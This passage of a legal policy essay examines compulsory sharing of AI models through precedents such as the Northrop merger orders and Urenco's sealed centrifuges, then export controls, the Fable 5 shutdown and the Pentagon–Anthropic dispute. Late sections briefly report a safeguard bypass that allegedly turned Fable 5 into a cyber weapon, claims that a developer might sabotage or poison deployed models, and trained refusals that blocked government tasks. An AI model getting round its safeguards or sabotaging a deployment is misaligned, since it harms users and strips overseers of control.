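Northrop's purchase of Orbital ATK in 2018, also for $7.8 billion, led to a similar but more troubled arrangement. Orbital ATK made solid rocket motors, which propel most American missiles, and had only one US competitor, Aerojet Rocketdyne. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2018), which shares responsibility for merger control with the Justice Department, said Northrop was one of four companies able to supply the US government with missile systems. Northrop settled with the FTC by agreeing to supply motors to its competitors without discrimination, set up a firewall, and accept a compliance officer from the Defense Department.

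According to the Department of Defense's *Notice to Publicize Consent Order, Notify Public of DoD Compliance Officer* (2024), the order covered motors for missiles launched from air, sea or land, but not motors for rockets that put satellites into space, and was to last until June 2038. Any competitor for a missile contract could use it. As with the satellite sensors, the competitor received a finished part and related services.

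Other defence companies thought the terms were too loose. Boeing wanted the compliance officer to approve Northrop's prices and read its missile proposals before Northrop submitted them. The FTC consulted the Defense Department and refused, because prior approval could delay important weapons or make them more expensive. The officer could still demand the documents afterwards. Raytheon worried about an exception that let Northrop keep jointly developed motor technology from other bidders in the same competition. The FTC kept the exception to give companies a reason to develop something new, but said technology of general use would be available to rivals in later competitions.

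Aerojet had the opposite complaint, that missile makers would expect to get Northrop's motors at the price Northrop charged itself and would stop asking Aerojet for bids. The FTC answered that Northrop could still charge a fee. Aerojet was right to raise the issue, and a similar concern later led Judge Mehta to reject marginal-cost pricing for Google's search results. A cheap compulsory licence to the best AI model could likewise undercut developers trying to sell the second-best model.

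The first big competition under the order was for a new intercontinental ballistic missile, now called Sentinel. Boeing withdrew in July 2019. Inside Defense's *Northrop says it has received 'civil investigative demand' from Federal Trade Commission* quotes a Boeing spokesman as saying that doubts about Northrop's compliance were "one of the factors". The FTC began an investigation that October. Northrop was the only remaining bidder, and the Air Force awarded it a $13.3 billion contract in September 2020, according to SpaceNews.

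Politico reported in 2022 that the FTC was considering legal action. Northrop's chief executive, Kathy Warden, replied that the company had an "extensive compliance program" and had worked closely with the government (ExchangeMonitor, *Northrop CEO says company complying with FTC order mandating competition*, 2022). The FTC has not publicly established a violation, and Boeing may have had other reasons to withdraw, so the episode does not prove that Northrop discriminated. But the order did not give Boeing enough confidence to bid, and the investigation was still open almost two years after Northrop won the contract. The Air Force's quick decisions under the TRW decree look better by comparison, although Northrop's rivals never tested them on anything this large.

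In April 2026 Northrop asked the FTC to cancel the order, arguing that newer companies such as Anduril and X-Bow had entered the market and that the paperwork was slowing production. Lockheed replied that none of the new companies had reached full-scale production, according to Breaking Defense's *Lockheed opposes Northrop bid to remove firewall on solid rocket motor business* (2026). Northrop was still the only supplier of some large motors, including those for the Trident D5 missile carried by American nuclear submarines.

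The FTC granted part of Northrop's request in November. Newsroom America's *FTC Narrows 2018 Northrop Grumman Order to Large Solid Rocket Motors* (2026) reports that the order now applies only to missile competitions involving large motors. This seems a sensible compromise, since rivals have the fewest alternatives for large motors. It also shows the value of an access order that can be revised as the market changes. If Northrop had given its rivals complete designs in 2018, the FTC could not have taken back the designs for the smaller motors.

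Northrop accepted each set of conditions to complete a merger, and it could have kept its technology to itself by abandoning the deal. In the TRW case it also promised not to ask the court later to change the terms on the ground that they were too difficult. A developer that lost an antitrust case would have made no such promise and would probably appeal, as Google has done. The Justice Department also stressed the "unique circumstances" of the TRW merger, and Arnold & Porter's *FTC Approves Northrop Grumman's Acquisition of Orbital ATK with Behavioral Conditions* (2018) suggests that the FTC was more willing to accept conditions on Northrop's behaviour because the government was the sole buyer.

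### Centrifuges that the host cannot open

Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent, while a nuclear weapon typically needs about 90 percent. Gas centrifuges raise the percentage by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. A plant can produce either fuel or bomb material, depending on how its operators connect the machines and how long they run them.

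In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs belonging to Urenco, an enrichment company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. He used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Losing the designs was more dangerous than losing a shipment of reactor fuel, because whoever had them could build more centrifuges.

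The three governments have since let Urenco's centrifuges go abroad without the designs. The Treaty of Washington, which they signed with the United States in 1992, allowed an enrichment plant on American soil. The Treaty of Cardiff, signed with France in 2005, did the same for a plant at Tricastin. Both use a "black box" arrangement. Enrichment Technology Company (ETC) makes the centrifuges in Europe and installs them at the site. The operator feeds in uranium gas and collects the enriched product, but its staff are not allowed to look inside the machines or learn how to make them.

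Only a country that the three governments have accepted as a treaty partner can host a plant. The treaties require the host to protect any classified information and to use the plant for peaceful purposes only. National regulators license the plants, and international inspectors track nuclear material at Tricastin. The peaceful-use condition also applies to the uranium after it leaves the plant. The US Energy Department has taken the view that it cannot use Urenco's fuel in the reactors that make tritium for American nuclear weapons, even though Urenco produces it in New Mexico.

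The French treaty also raised a competition problem. Areva, the French nuclear company, bought half of ETC, so two competing enrichment companies now owned the supplier of their most important equipment. The European Commission approved the purchase in 2004 on conditions that included stronger barriers to the flow of commercial information between ETC and its owners. Although Areva owned half of ETC, it was not allowed to see the company's central technology.

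Both plants work. The New Mexico plant began production in 2010, and the Tricastin plant began in 2011, replacing a much older plant that used vastly more electricity. There are no public reports of either host obtaining the designs through its plant. This is the most encouraging of these precedents because the recipients got almost all the practical benefit of the technology without being able to reproduce it. Keeping an AI model on sealed computers would apply the same idea.

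But the security risk was unusually low. The United States and France already had nuclear weapons and their own enrichment plants, and the Americans had spent years developing a different centrifuge. Neither had much reason to break open a machine and damage relations with three allies. A hostile government that controlled the building could ignore the seals. The treaties also took years to negotiate between countries that all wanted the plants built, and nobody forced Urenco to take part.

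### Samples of patented microbes

The written description in a patent is often not enough to reproduce a newly isolated bacterium, because someone who followed it might never find the same strain. Many patent offices therefore require the inventor to deposit a sample that others can obtain. Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, one deposit at a recognised collection counts in every member country.

The collection must keep the sample for at least 30 years, and for at least five years after the latest request for it. The inventor can always obtain it or authorise someone else to obtain it. Other people generally need a patent office to certify that the relevant patent law entitles them to a sample. Once a patent office has granted a patent and notified the collection, the office can let the collection supply anyone who asks without a separate certificate.

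In the United States, the inventor normally has to lift all restrictions on access to the microbe when the patent is granted. European patent law lets the inventor insist that samples go only to an independent expert until the patent is granted. Anyone who receives a sample in Europe must also promise not to pass it on and to use it only for experiments while the patent or application remains in force. The restriction to experiments does not apply to someone using the microbe under a compulsory licence. Without this exception, the licensee would have permission to make a product but not to use the microbe needed to make it.

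A patent office checks that the applicant has a legal right to the sample but does not assess whether the applicant can be trusted with it, so other laws have to deal with the danger. Under Article 5 of the Budapest Treaty, countries may restrict imports and exports of deposited microbes where this is necessary for national security, health or the environment. Many collections also refuse the more dangerous pathogens.

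Those other laws have sometimes been inadequate. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by post from the American Type Culture Collection, which also stores patent deposits. Harris used the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. The order showed how little a collection might know about its customers, although it had nothing to do with a patent. Prosecutors had to charge Harris with fraud because possessing the bacteria was not a crime.

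Congress tightened the rules on transfers the following year, and again after the anthrax letters of 2001. Laboratories that want anthrax, plague or other listed agents must now register with the government, and the people who handle them must pass a background check. The supplier also needs official approval for each transfer, and a patent does not exempt anyone from these requirements.

Scientists have used the deposit system routinely for decades, and no attack is known to have involved a sample obtained through it. This is only modest evidence that the system is safe, because most patented microbes are harmless and make products such as enzymes, food ingredients and medicines.

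Of all these arrangements, a microbial deposit is the most like a transfer of model weights, because the recipient gets the technology itself and can grow as much of it as it likes. If the recipient breaks its promise not to share the microbe, the inventor and the collection may never find out. But unlike a developer ordered to share its weights, the inventor chose to accept that risk in return for a patent and could have kept the microbe secret instead.

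### Screening, delivery and consent

| Precedent | Who screens the recipient | What the recipient gets | Did the owner agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 153 | The nuclear regulator, under separate licensing rules | Permission to use a published invention | No, but there is no known licence |
| The Northrop orders | The Defense Department, through security clearances | Finished sensors or motors, with related information or services | Yes, to complete a merger |
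| The centrifuge treaties | The supplier governments | Use of machines it cannot examine | Yes |
| The Budapest Treaty | Health and security authorities, for dangerous microbes | A living sample | Yes, to obtain a patent |

Different authorities usually decide who should get access to a technology and who is safe to have it. A patent office or competition agency can leave the question of safety to the bodies that license reactors, clear defence contractors or register laboratories. The Google judgment combines the two decisions by making national security part of the definition of a qualified competitor.

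A court could use an existing vetting system rather than create a new one, which would be quicker. For example, it could give a model only to companies already cleared for classified work. But many cleared companies are large defence contractors, while the rivals most in need of help might be start-ups that have never applied for clearance. Clearance also shows that a company can keep military secrets, which is not quite the same as being able to stop its customers from misusing a powerful model.

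These arrangements are also easier to run when the technology's owner consents. Northrop's engineers had to help rivals fit its sensors, ETC's staff install the centrifuges, and an inventor whose deposited microbe dies has to replace it or risk losing the patent. Each had something to gain by cooperating. Microsoft had much less to gain from documenting its protocols for competitors, who waited years for a usable version.

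## Export controls and orders that conflict with them

Export controls require companies to get government permission before they send certain goods, software or technical information to foreign countries or foreign people. A court could therefore order a developer to share a model when another part of the government forbids the transfer. In June 2026, the US government used these controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, although no court had ordered Anthropic to share them.

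### How the American rules work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and related regulations. The State Department runs a separate system for weapons.

BIS publishes a list of controlled items, each with a classification number. An exporter looks up the item and then the destination, because the same machine may need a licence for China but not for Canada. Most ordinary products are not on the list, and companies can usually export them freely.

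Other rules depend on who the recipient is or what they will do with an item, and can apply to items that are not on the list. For example, an American company cannot knowingly supply a missile programme in certain countries or sell to a company on the government's Entity List without a licence. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended some of these restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but it soon suspended the change. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps it suspended until January 10, 2027. The rules for advanced chips are stricter. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), they require a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, wherever the company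 is located.

BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letters are confidential and take effect immediately, and BIS does not have to seek public comment first.

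A licence usually comes with conditions. A rule published in the Federal Register for certain chip exports to China caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese recipient must also screen its own customers and stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. BIS could attach similar conditions to a licence for model weights.

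Export controls generally don't cover published information, including the content of published patents. A compulsory patent licence therefore seldom conflicts with them, unless the owner also has to hand over secret know-how. If a court made a developer publish its model weights for anyone to download, people could apparently send them abroad afterwards without an export licence. The controls would still apply if the court instead ordered the developer to give the weights to one rival in confidence, even though this is less dangerous than publication.

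### How a domestic transfer becomes an export

A court might order a developer in San Francisco to give its weights to another company in the city. If the weights stay at that company and only Americans work with them, there is no export. But if one of the company's engineers is an Indian citizen on a work visa, giving that engineer controlled technology is a deemed export, which the law treats as an export to India. The relevant country is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign for this purpose.

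The company might also copy the weights to a data centre in Ireland, which is an export even if everyone with a password is American. BIS makes an exception for files that stay encrypted all the way from sender to recipient, as long as nobody deliberately stores them in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. The exception is useful for backups but not for running the model, because a server has to decrypt the weights to run it.

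It is much less clear whether export controls cover hosted access. BIS said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they cannot download it and receive no code or controlled technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, calls this the agency's historical position. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

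### A control on weights that nobody enforced

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mostly concerned chips, but it also put model weights on the control list for the first time, under entry 4E091. The entry covered models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, unless their developers had already published the weights.

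The rule also addressed transfers inside the United States. Faegre Drinker (2025) describes a warning to American cloud companies about training an advanced model for a foreign company's US subsidiary and then handing over the weights, which the subsidiary might pass to its parent. A court order requiring a developer to supply such a subsidiary would create the same risk.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month the new head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials to ignore it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Most of the text, including the entry for weights, stayed in the regulations until BIS formally removed it on November 19, 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the government had never enforced the rule.

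The control list therefore no longer has an entry for the weights of advanced models. Exporting weights can still require a licence because of who will receive them or what the recipient will do with them, or because BIS has sent the developer a letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that BIS could also use a temporary category, 0Y521, to publish a control on every developer.

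The November rule restricts remote use of computing power by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The licence is for the chips, so the rule does not directly settle whether using a hosted model is an export.

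### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic announced two models on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 was a restricted version for selected organisations, with fewer limits on its ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model. The requirement also applied to foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

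The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check its users' nationalities in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

The government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards found by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the method made the model work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. In its *Statement on the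 US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger.

More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's view in an open letter. The letter is some evidence for that view, but the government never published its evidence, so outsiders could not properly judge how serious the flaw was. The government also had a poor relationship with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. This made it harder to believe that security was the only consideration.

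Lutnick relied on a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, and on a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Both powers exist, but neither obviously applies here. The regulation names particular countries, whereas the letter also covered Canadians and Britons. Four members of Congress, from both parties, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires for emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026). Kessler told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, according to S&P Global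 (2026).

The larger legal problem was identifying what Anthropic had supposedly exported. Rozenshtein distinguishes between the weights, the answers and the use of the running model. Weights are the best fit for export law, but Anthropic's customers never receive them. An answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build, say, a hacking tool on the control list. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and, as Harvard Law Review notes, did not mention particular answers or tools.

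Commerce could argue that using a model amounts to obtaining it, because a user can collect enough answers to train an imitation. This argument has some basis, since American companies have accused Chinese developers of doing so on a large scale. A good reply in Harvard Law Review is that someone with a program's object code can partly reconstruct its source code, yet the deemed export rule explicitly excludes object code. If that risk is not enough to make sharing object code a deemed export, the risk of imitation seems a weak reason to treat every conversation with a model as one.

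The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion, an American customer with developers working from Canada, sued the US government on June 23. Legion said that losing Fable 5 threatened its existence. Anthropic got the models back a week later through negotiation, and no court is known to have ruled on whether the letter was lawful.

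Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use it. He could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he lifted the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, to tell the government about malicious use, and to work with it on future releases. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, while Mythos 5 was cleared only for organisations in the United States.

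The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes that Congress require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before the government can suspend a widely used model. The finding would go to congressional committees within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. The finding would also give a judge at least a written reason for an export control that blocked a court order.

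Officials still talk about using export controls to influence AI companies. In October 2026 Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and a member of President Trump's AI task force, vowed to use them and other executive powers against companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. After such a threat, a judge might not be able to tell whether the government rejected a transfer because the recipient was dangerous or because it wanted something from the developer.

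### An order for four rivals

Suppose a court finds that a developer broke antitrust law and orders it to give its model weights to four American companies. Each has passed a national security check like the one for qualified competitors in the Google case.

- Company A has only American staff and servers in the United States.
- Company B has servers in the United States, but a third of its engineers are foreign nationals on work visas.
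- Company C has American staff but runs its products from a data centre in Ireland.
- Company D has American staff and servers but belongs to a Japanese parent.

The control list has no entry for weights, so none of the four would normally need a licence for the file itself. The lawyers would still have to check for barred users and uses, and would have to check the chip rules if a company wanted to use a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips there but exempts American-owned companies that meet its reporting conditions.

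Suppose Commerce sends the developer and all four companies letters like the one Anthropic received. It would have to write to all of them, because a letter to the developer alone might not bind a rival that already had the weights.

| Company | If it receives the weights | If it gets hosted access on the developer's US servers |
|---|---|---|
| A | No licence | No licence |
| B | Licence before any foreign engineer can work with the weights | Licence for the foreign engineers if using a model is an export, as the June letter assumed. None under BIS's older opinions |
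| C | Licence to copy the weights to Ireland | No licence for its American staff |
| D | No licence while the weights stay with its American staff. Licence before the parent can have them | The same for its American staff. Use by the parent raises the same question as Company B's engineers |

The company that makes the transfer normally has to apply for the licence. If the developer sends the file directly to Ireland, the developer needs the licence. If the developer delivers the file in Virginia and Company C copies it to Ireland, Company C needs it. Company B would apply for its own engineers. A decree that only requires the developer to "obtain all necessary approvals" would therefore miss the applications that Companies B and C may have to make.

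The court's order would not count as a licence. Commerce would not be a party to the antitrust case, and the judge could not simply order it to approve the transfer, even if the Justice Department had brought the case. Challenging a refusal separately would also be difficult, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies ordinarily use to contest agency decisions. A company could still argue that BIS had exceeded its legal powers, as Legion did, or had violated the Constitution. Judges tend to be cautious about both arguments when national security is involved.

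The judge also could not reasonably punish the developer for obeying the refusal. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), an American court had ordered a Swiss company to produce bank records that Swiss law prohibited it from disclosing. The company had made real efforts to get permission, so the Supreme Court held that the judge should not have dismissed its case for failing to comply. But a judge could still take the missing evidence into account. By the same reasoning, a developer would have to make a serious attempt to get a licence. This requirement matters because the developer would be happy to be refused, and could submit a vague application, exaggerate the danger or quietly encourage officials to say no.

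If Commerce still refused, the court could change how each company received access. Company C could rent servers in the United States. Company B could set up a separate team of citizens and permanent residents. However, US employment law limits how far it can choose staff by citizenship, and the company might lose the people best able to use the model. Company D could keep its parent's employees away from the weights, much as Northrop separated its satellite businesses. The court could also order hosted access instead, but a control as broad as the June letter would still exclude Company B's foreign engineers. If no safe and lawful form of access remained, the judge would have to use other remedies, such as banning the exclusive contracts that had caused the problem.

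### Making access conditional on approval

A decree can address conflicts with export controls from the start. Microsoft's judgment let the company withhold technology if a government agency lawfully ordered it to, and Northrop's satellite decree made its transfers subject to arms export rules. Neither provides much detail about what happens while the parties wait for a government decision.

A 1995 executive order generally gives agencies up to 90 days to decide on a licence application or refer it to the president. If a model has a six-month lead, a 90-day wait uses up half of it. Some companies could start immediately while others waited for a licence, so the remedy for one antitrust violation would give some rivals an advantage over others. Making every company wait for the last licence would treat them equally but would mostly help the developer. It seems better to treat each company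 separately and charge less to those that start late. A royalty on sales would do this automatically, whereas a fixed share of the development cost would need a discount.

The decree could require the developer to file its export licence applications within, say, ten days and to send copies to the technical committee. The rivals should be able to correct any mistakes in them about their own security. Once a licence arrived, the developer would have a fixed number of days to deliver. Any conditions in the licence would become conditions of access, so a company that broke them would also violate the court's order.

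Lutnick's letter of June 26 is a useful model for the approval. It named the organisations that could use Mythos 5 and also cleared their foreign employees, which would solve most of Company B's problem in one step. But Lutnick could remove any organisation at any time. If officials can withdraw approval at will, a cautious court should start with hosted access, which is easier to end, and order delivery of the weights only if hosted access proves inadequate.

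The judge should also avoid promising a result that depends on the Commerce Department's approval. A decree could order transfer of the model weights, hosted access if Commerce refuses to allow the transfer, and a stronger ban on the unlawful conduct if Commerce refuses hosted access too. Unless the decree sets these alternatives in advance, the parties would have to negotiate a new remedy after a refusal, while the model became obsolete.

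### TikTok and China's export rules

The best-known transfer order to conflict with another country's export controls concerned TikTok, the video app owned by the Beijing company ByteDance. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Two weeks later, China's commerce and science ministries began requiring an export licence for technology that makes personalised recommendations based on data analysis. The rule did not name TikTok, but its description plainly fitted the algorithm that chooses the app's videos. American courts blocked Trump's attempts to ban the app, and the sale never happened.

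Congress tried again in April 2024 with a law that prohibited American app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok after January 19, 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. The sale had to end any operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. ByteDance told a federal appeals court that China would not allow it to sell the algorithm. The court upheld the law anyway and held China responsible for the burden on TikTok's American users. The Supreme Court also upheld the law, two days before the deadline.

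Trump returned to office the day after the deadline and repeatedly postponed enforcement. A deal was close in April 2025, but China withheld approval after Trump announced new tariffs. The two governments agreed on a framework that September, and a Chinese regulator said it would include a licence for the algorithm. Trump then declared that the plan satisfied the 2024 law.

The deal closed on January 22, 2026, and a new American joint venture took charge of US user data and the algorithm. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor, each own 15 percent, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent. The venture retrains the algorithm on American users' data and stores it in Oracle's cloud, while ByteDance keeps businesses such as advertising and online shopping.

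China's export rule did not completely stop the transfer, but it seems to have helped turn a sale of the algorithm into a licence. The United States got a copy that an American company could retrain and guard. Congress had demanded an end to all cooperation with ByteDance on the algorithm. It is doubtful that the licence achieved this, but the law left that decision to the president. The full terms of the licence are not public, so outsiders cannot check how much the American venture still depends on ByteDance.

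The settlement took almost five and a half years and the involvement of two presidents, who could also bargain over tariffs, whereas a judge has nothing comparable to offer. American courts could uphold the demand for a sale, but they could not make China issue a licence.

An American AI developer could be in ByteDance's position if the European Commission ordered it to give its weights to a European rival. The Commission could fine the developer for refusing, and the Commerce Department could punish it for complying. The developer might satisfy both by keeping the weights in the United States and selling the rival hosted access, provided Commerce did not treat that access as an export too.

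## Access for governments, regulators, researchers and litigants

A government may want a technology for its own use, and regulators, researchers and litigants may need to examine one without competing with its owner. Orders granting such access don't give a rival the benefit of the owner's investment, but the recipient can still misuse the technology or fail to protect it from theft. The strongest American power to compel supply dates from the Korean War, and in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic.

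### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the president could direct private industry for national defence. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. According to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), the extension in force during the Anthropic dispute ran to September 2026. Any later order under those powers depends on another renewal.

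Under Title I of the Act, the government can place a priority order, which the supplier has to fill before its other orders. If the Pentagon placed one for hosted access to an AI model, the developer would have to serve the Pentagon before its other customers. Those customers could not recover damages for the delay, because the Act protects a company that complies. The government uses priority orders regularly, including for software.

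Title I also lets the president require a capable company to accept a contract, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. The government used this allocation power to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories during the Korean War, and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents had barely used the power between those two emergencies, so its limits are largely untested.

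Unlike 28 U.S.C. 1498, which only gives the government permission to use an invention, the Defense Production Act can make the owner perform.

Title VII of the Act covers information. In 2023 President Biden used it to require AI developers to report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights, in an executive order that President Trump later revoked. Reporting on weights is far less intrusive than handing them over, but Biden's order makes it harder for a developer to argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all.

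### The Pentagon's demand for Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, details how the relationship broke down. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. National security agencies used versions called Claude Gov, which had fewer restrictions than the commercial model.

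That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought these concerns were understandable but would not let a supplier hold a veto over the military. In January 2026 he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI services contract.

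Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and the Pentagon's partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He did not issue an order under the Defense Production Act.

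The two threats are in tension, because an order under the Act would have treated Claude as essential to national defence, while the designation treated it as a danger. They are not strictly contradictory, since a buyer can value a product and distrust its supplier. But the Pentagon also expected Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, a long time to rely on a supplier it suspected of sabotage.

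### New terms or a new product

Since Hegseth never issued the order, no court has decided whether it would have been lawful. Rozenshtein argues that its legality depends on whether the government wanted the existing model without the contract terms or wanted Anthropic to retrain it.

The government has a fairly strong case for removing the terms. Doing so would leave Claude's weights and abilities unchanged, and the president can allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service it sells and that nobody can buy Claude without them. The regulations give this some support because, by default, a company can reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer that will not meet its regular terms of sale, though the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks neither side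 is certain to win, but that the broad wording on allocation favours the government.

Facts that emerged later help the government on this point. The restrictions on military use existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see the Pentagon's prompts. If deleting a clause does not change the model, it is hard to call the result a new product. The Pentagon already had a working copy of Claude on its systems and was asking for permission to use it differently.

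Permission would not have helped where Claude's training made it refuse a task. Anthropic cannot adjust a deployed model like ordinary software, so it would have had to train a replacement, which looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act defines "services" to include developing critical technology, and agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security have long claimed that they can make companies accept contracts for things they don't normally produce. Baker replies that Congress would have had to state such a power clearly. The Supreme Court's recent suspicion of agencies that find vast powers in ambiguous laws strengthens Baker's argument.

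The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had not given the courts that authority. The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a short statute that fills gaps in judges' powers. The government would start from a better position under the Defense Production Act, which expressly allows compulsion. Anthropic could also argue under the First Amendment that training a model expresses values, so forced retraining would make the company express values it rejects. Courts have not settled whether training counts as speech.

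An order to deliver model weights would raise the same question about existing products. A developer that had sold only hosted access could argue that it does not supply weights. Anthropic would find this harder to argue because it already provided models for installation on government systems.

Because wilful refusal is a crime, a company that received an order would probably comply under protest and immediately challenge it in court. The threat of an order can also be enough. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by the time Hegseth met Amodei.

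### Two designations in two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, which led to separate lawsuits. One law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

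On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, had denied it a hearing beforehand, and had no evidence that it was an adversary. The Pentagon's case relied on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

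The government then argued instead that the danger lay in future versions, which Anthropic might poison. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. She also cited an email in which Michael told Amodei, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Her ruling set aside the designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

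The D.C. Circuit took a different view of the 2018 law. In April it declined to suspend that designation while it heard the case, and on September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court relied on the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. At least one of those incidents is weaker evidence than it sounds, because according to Lin's judgment, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

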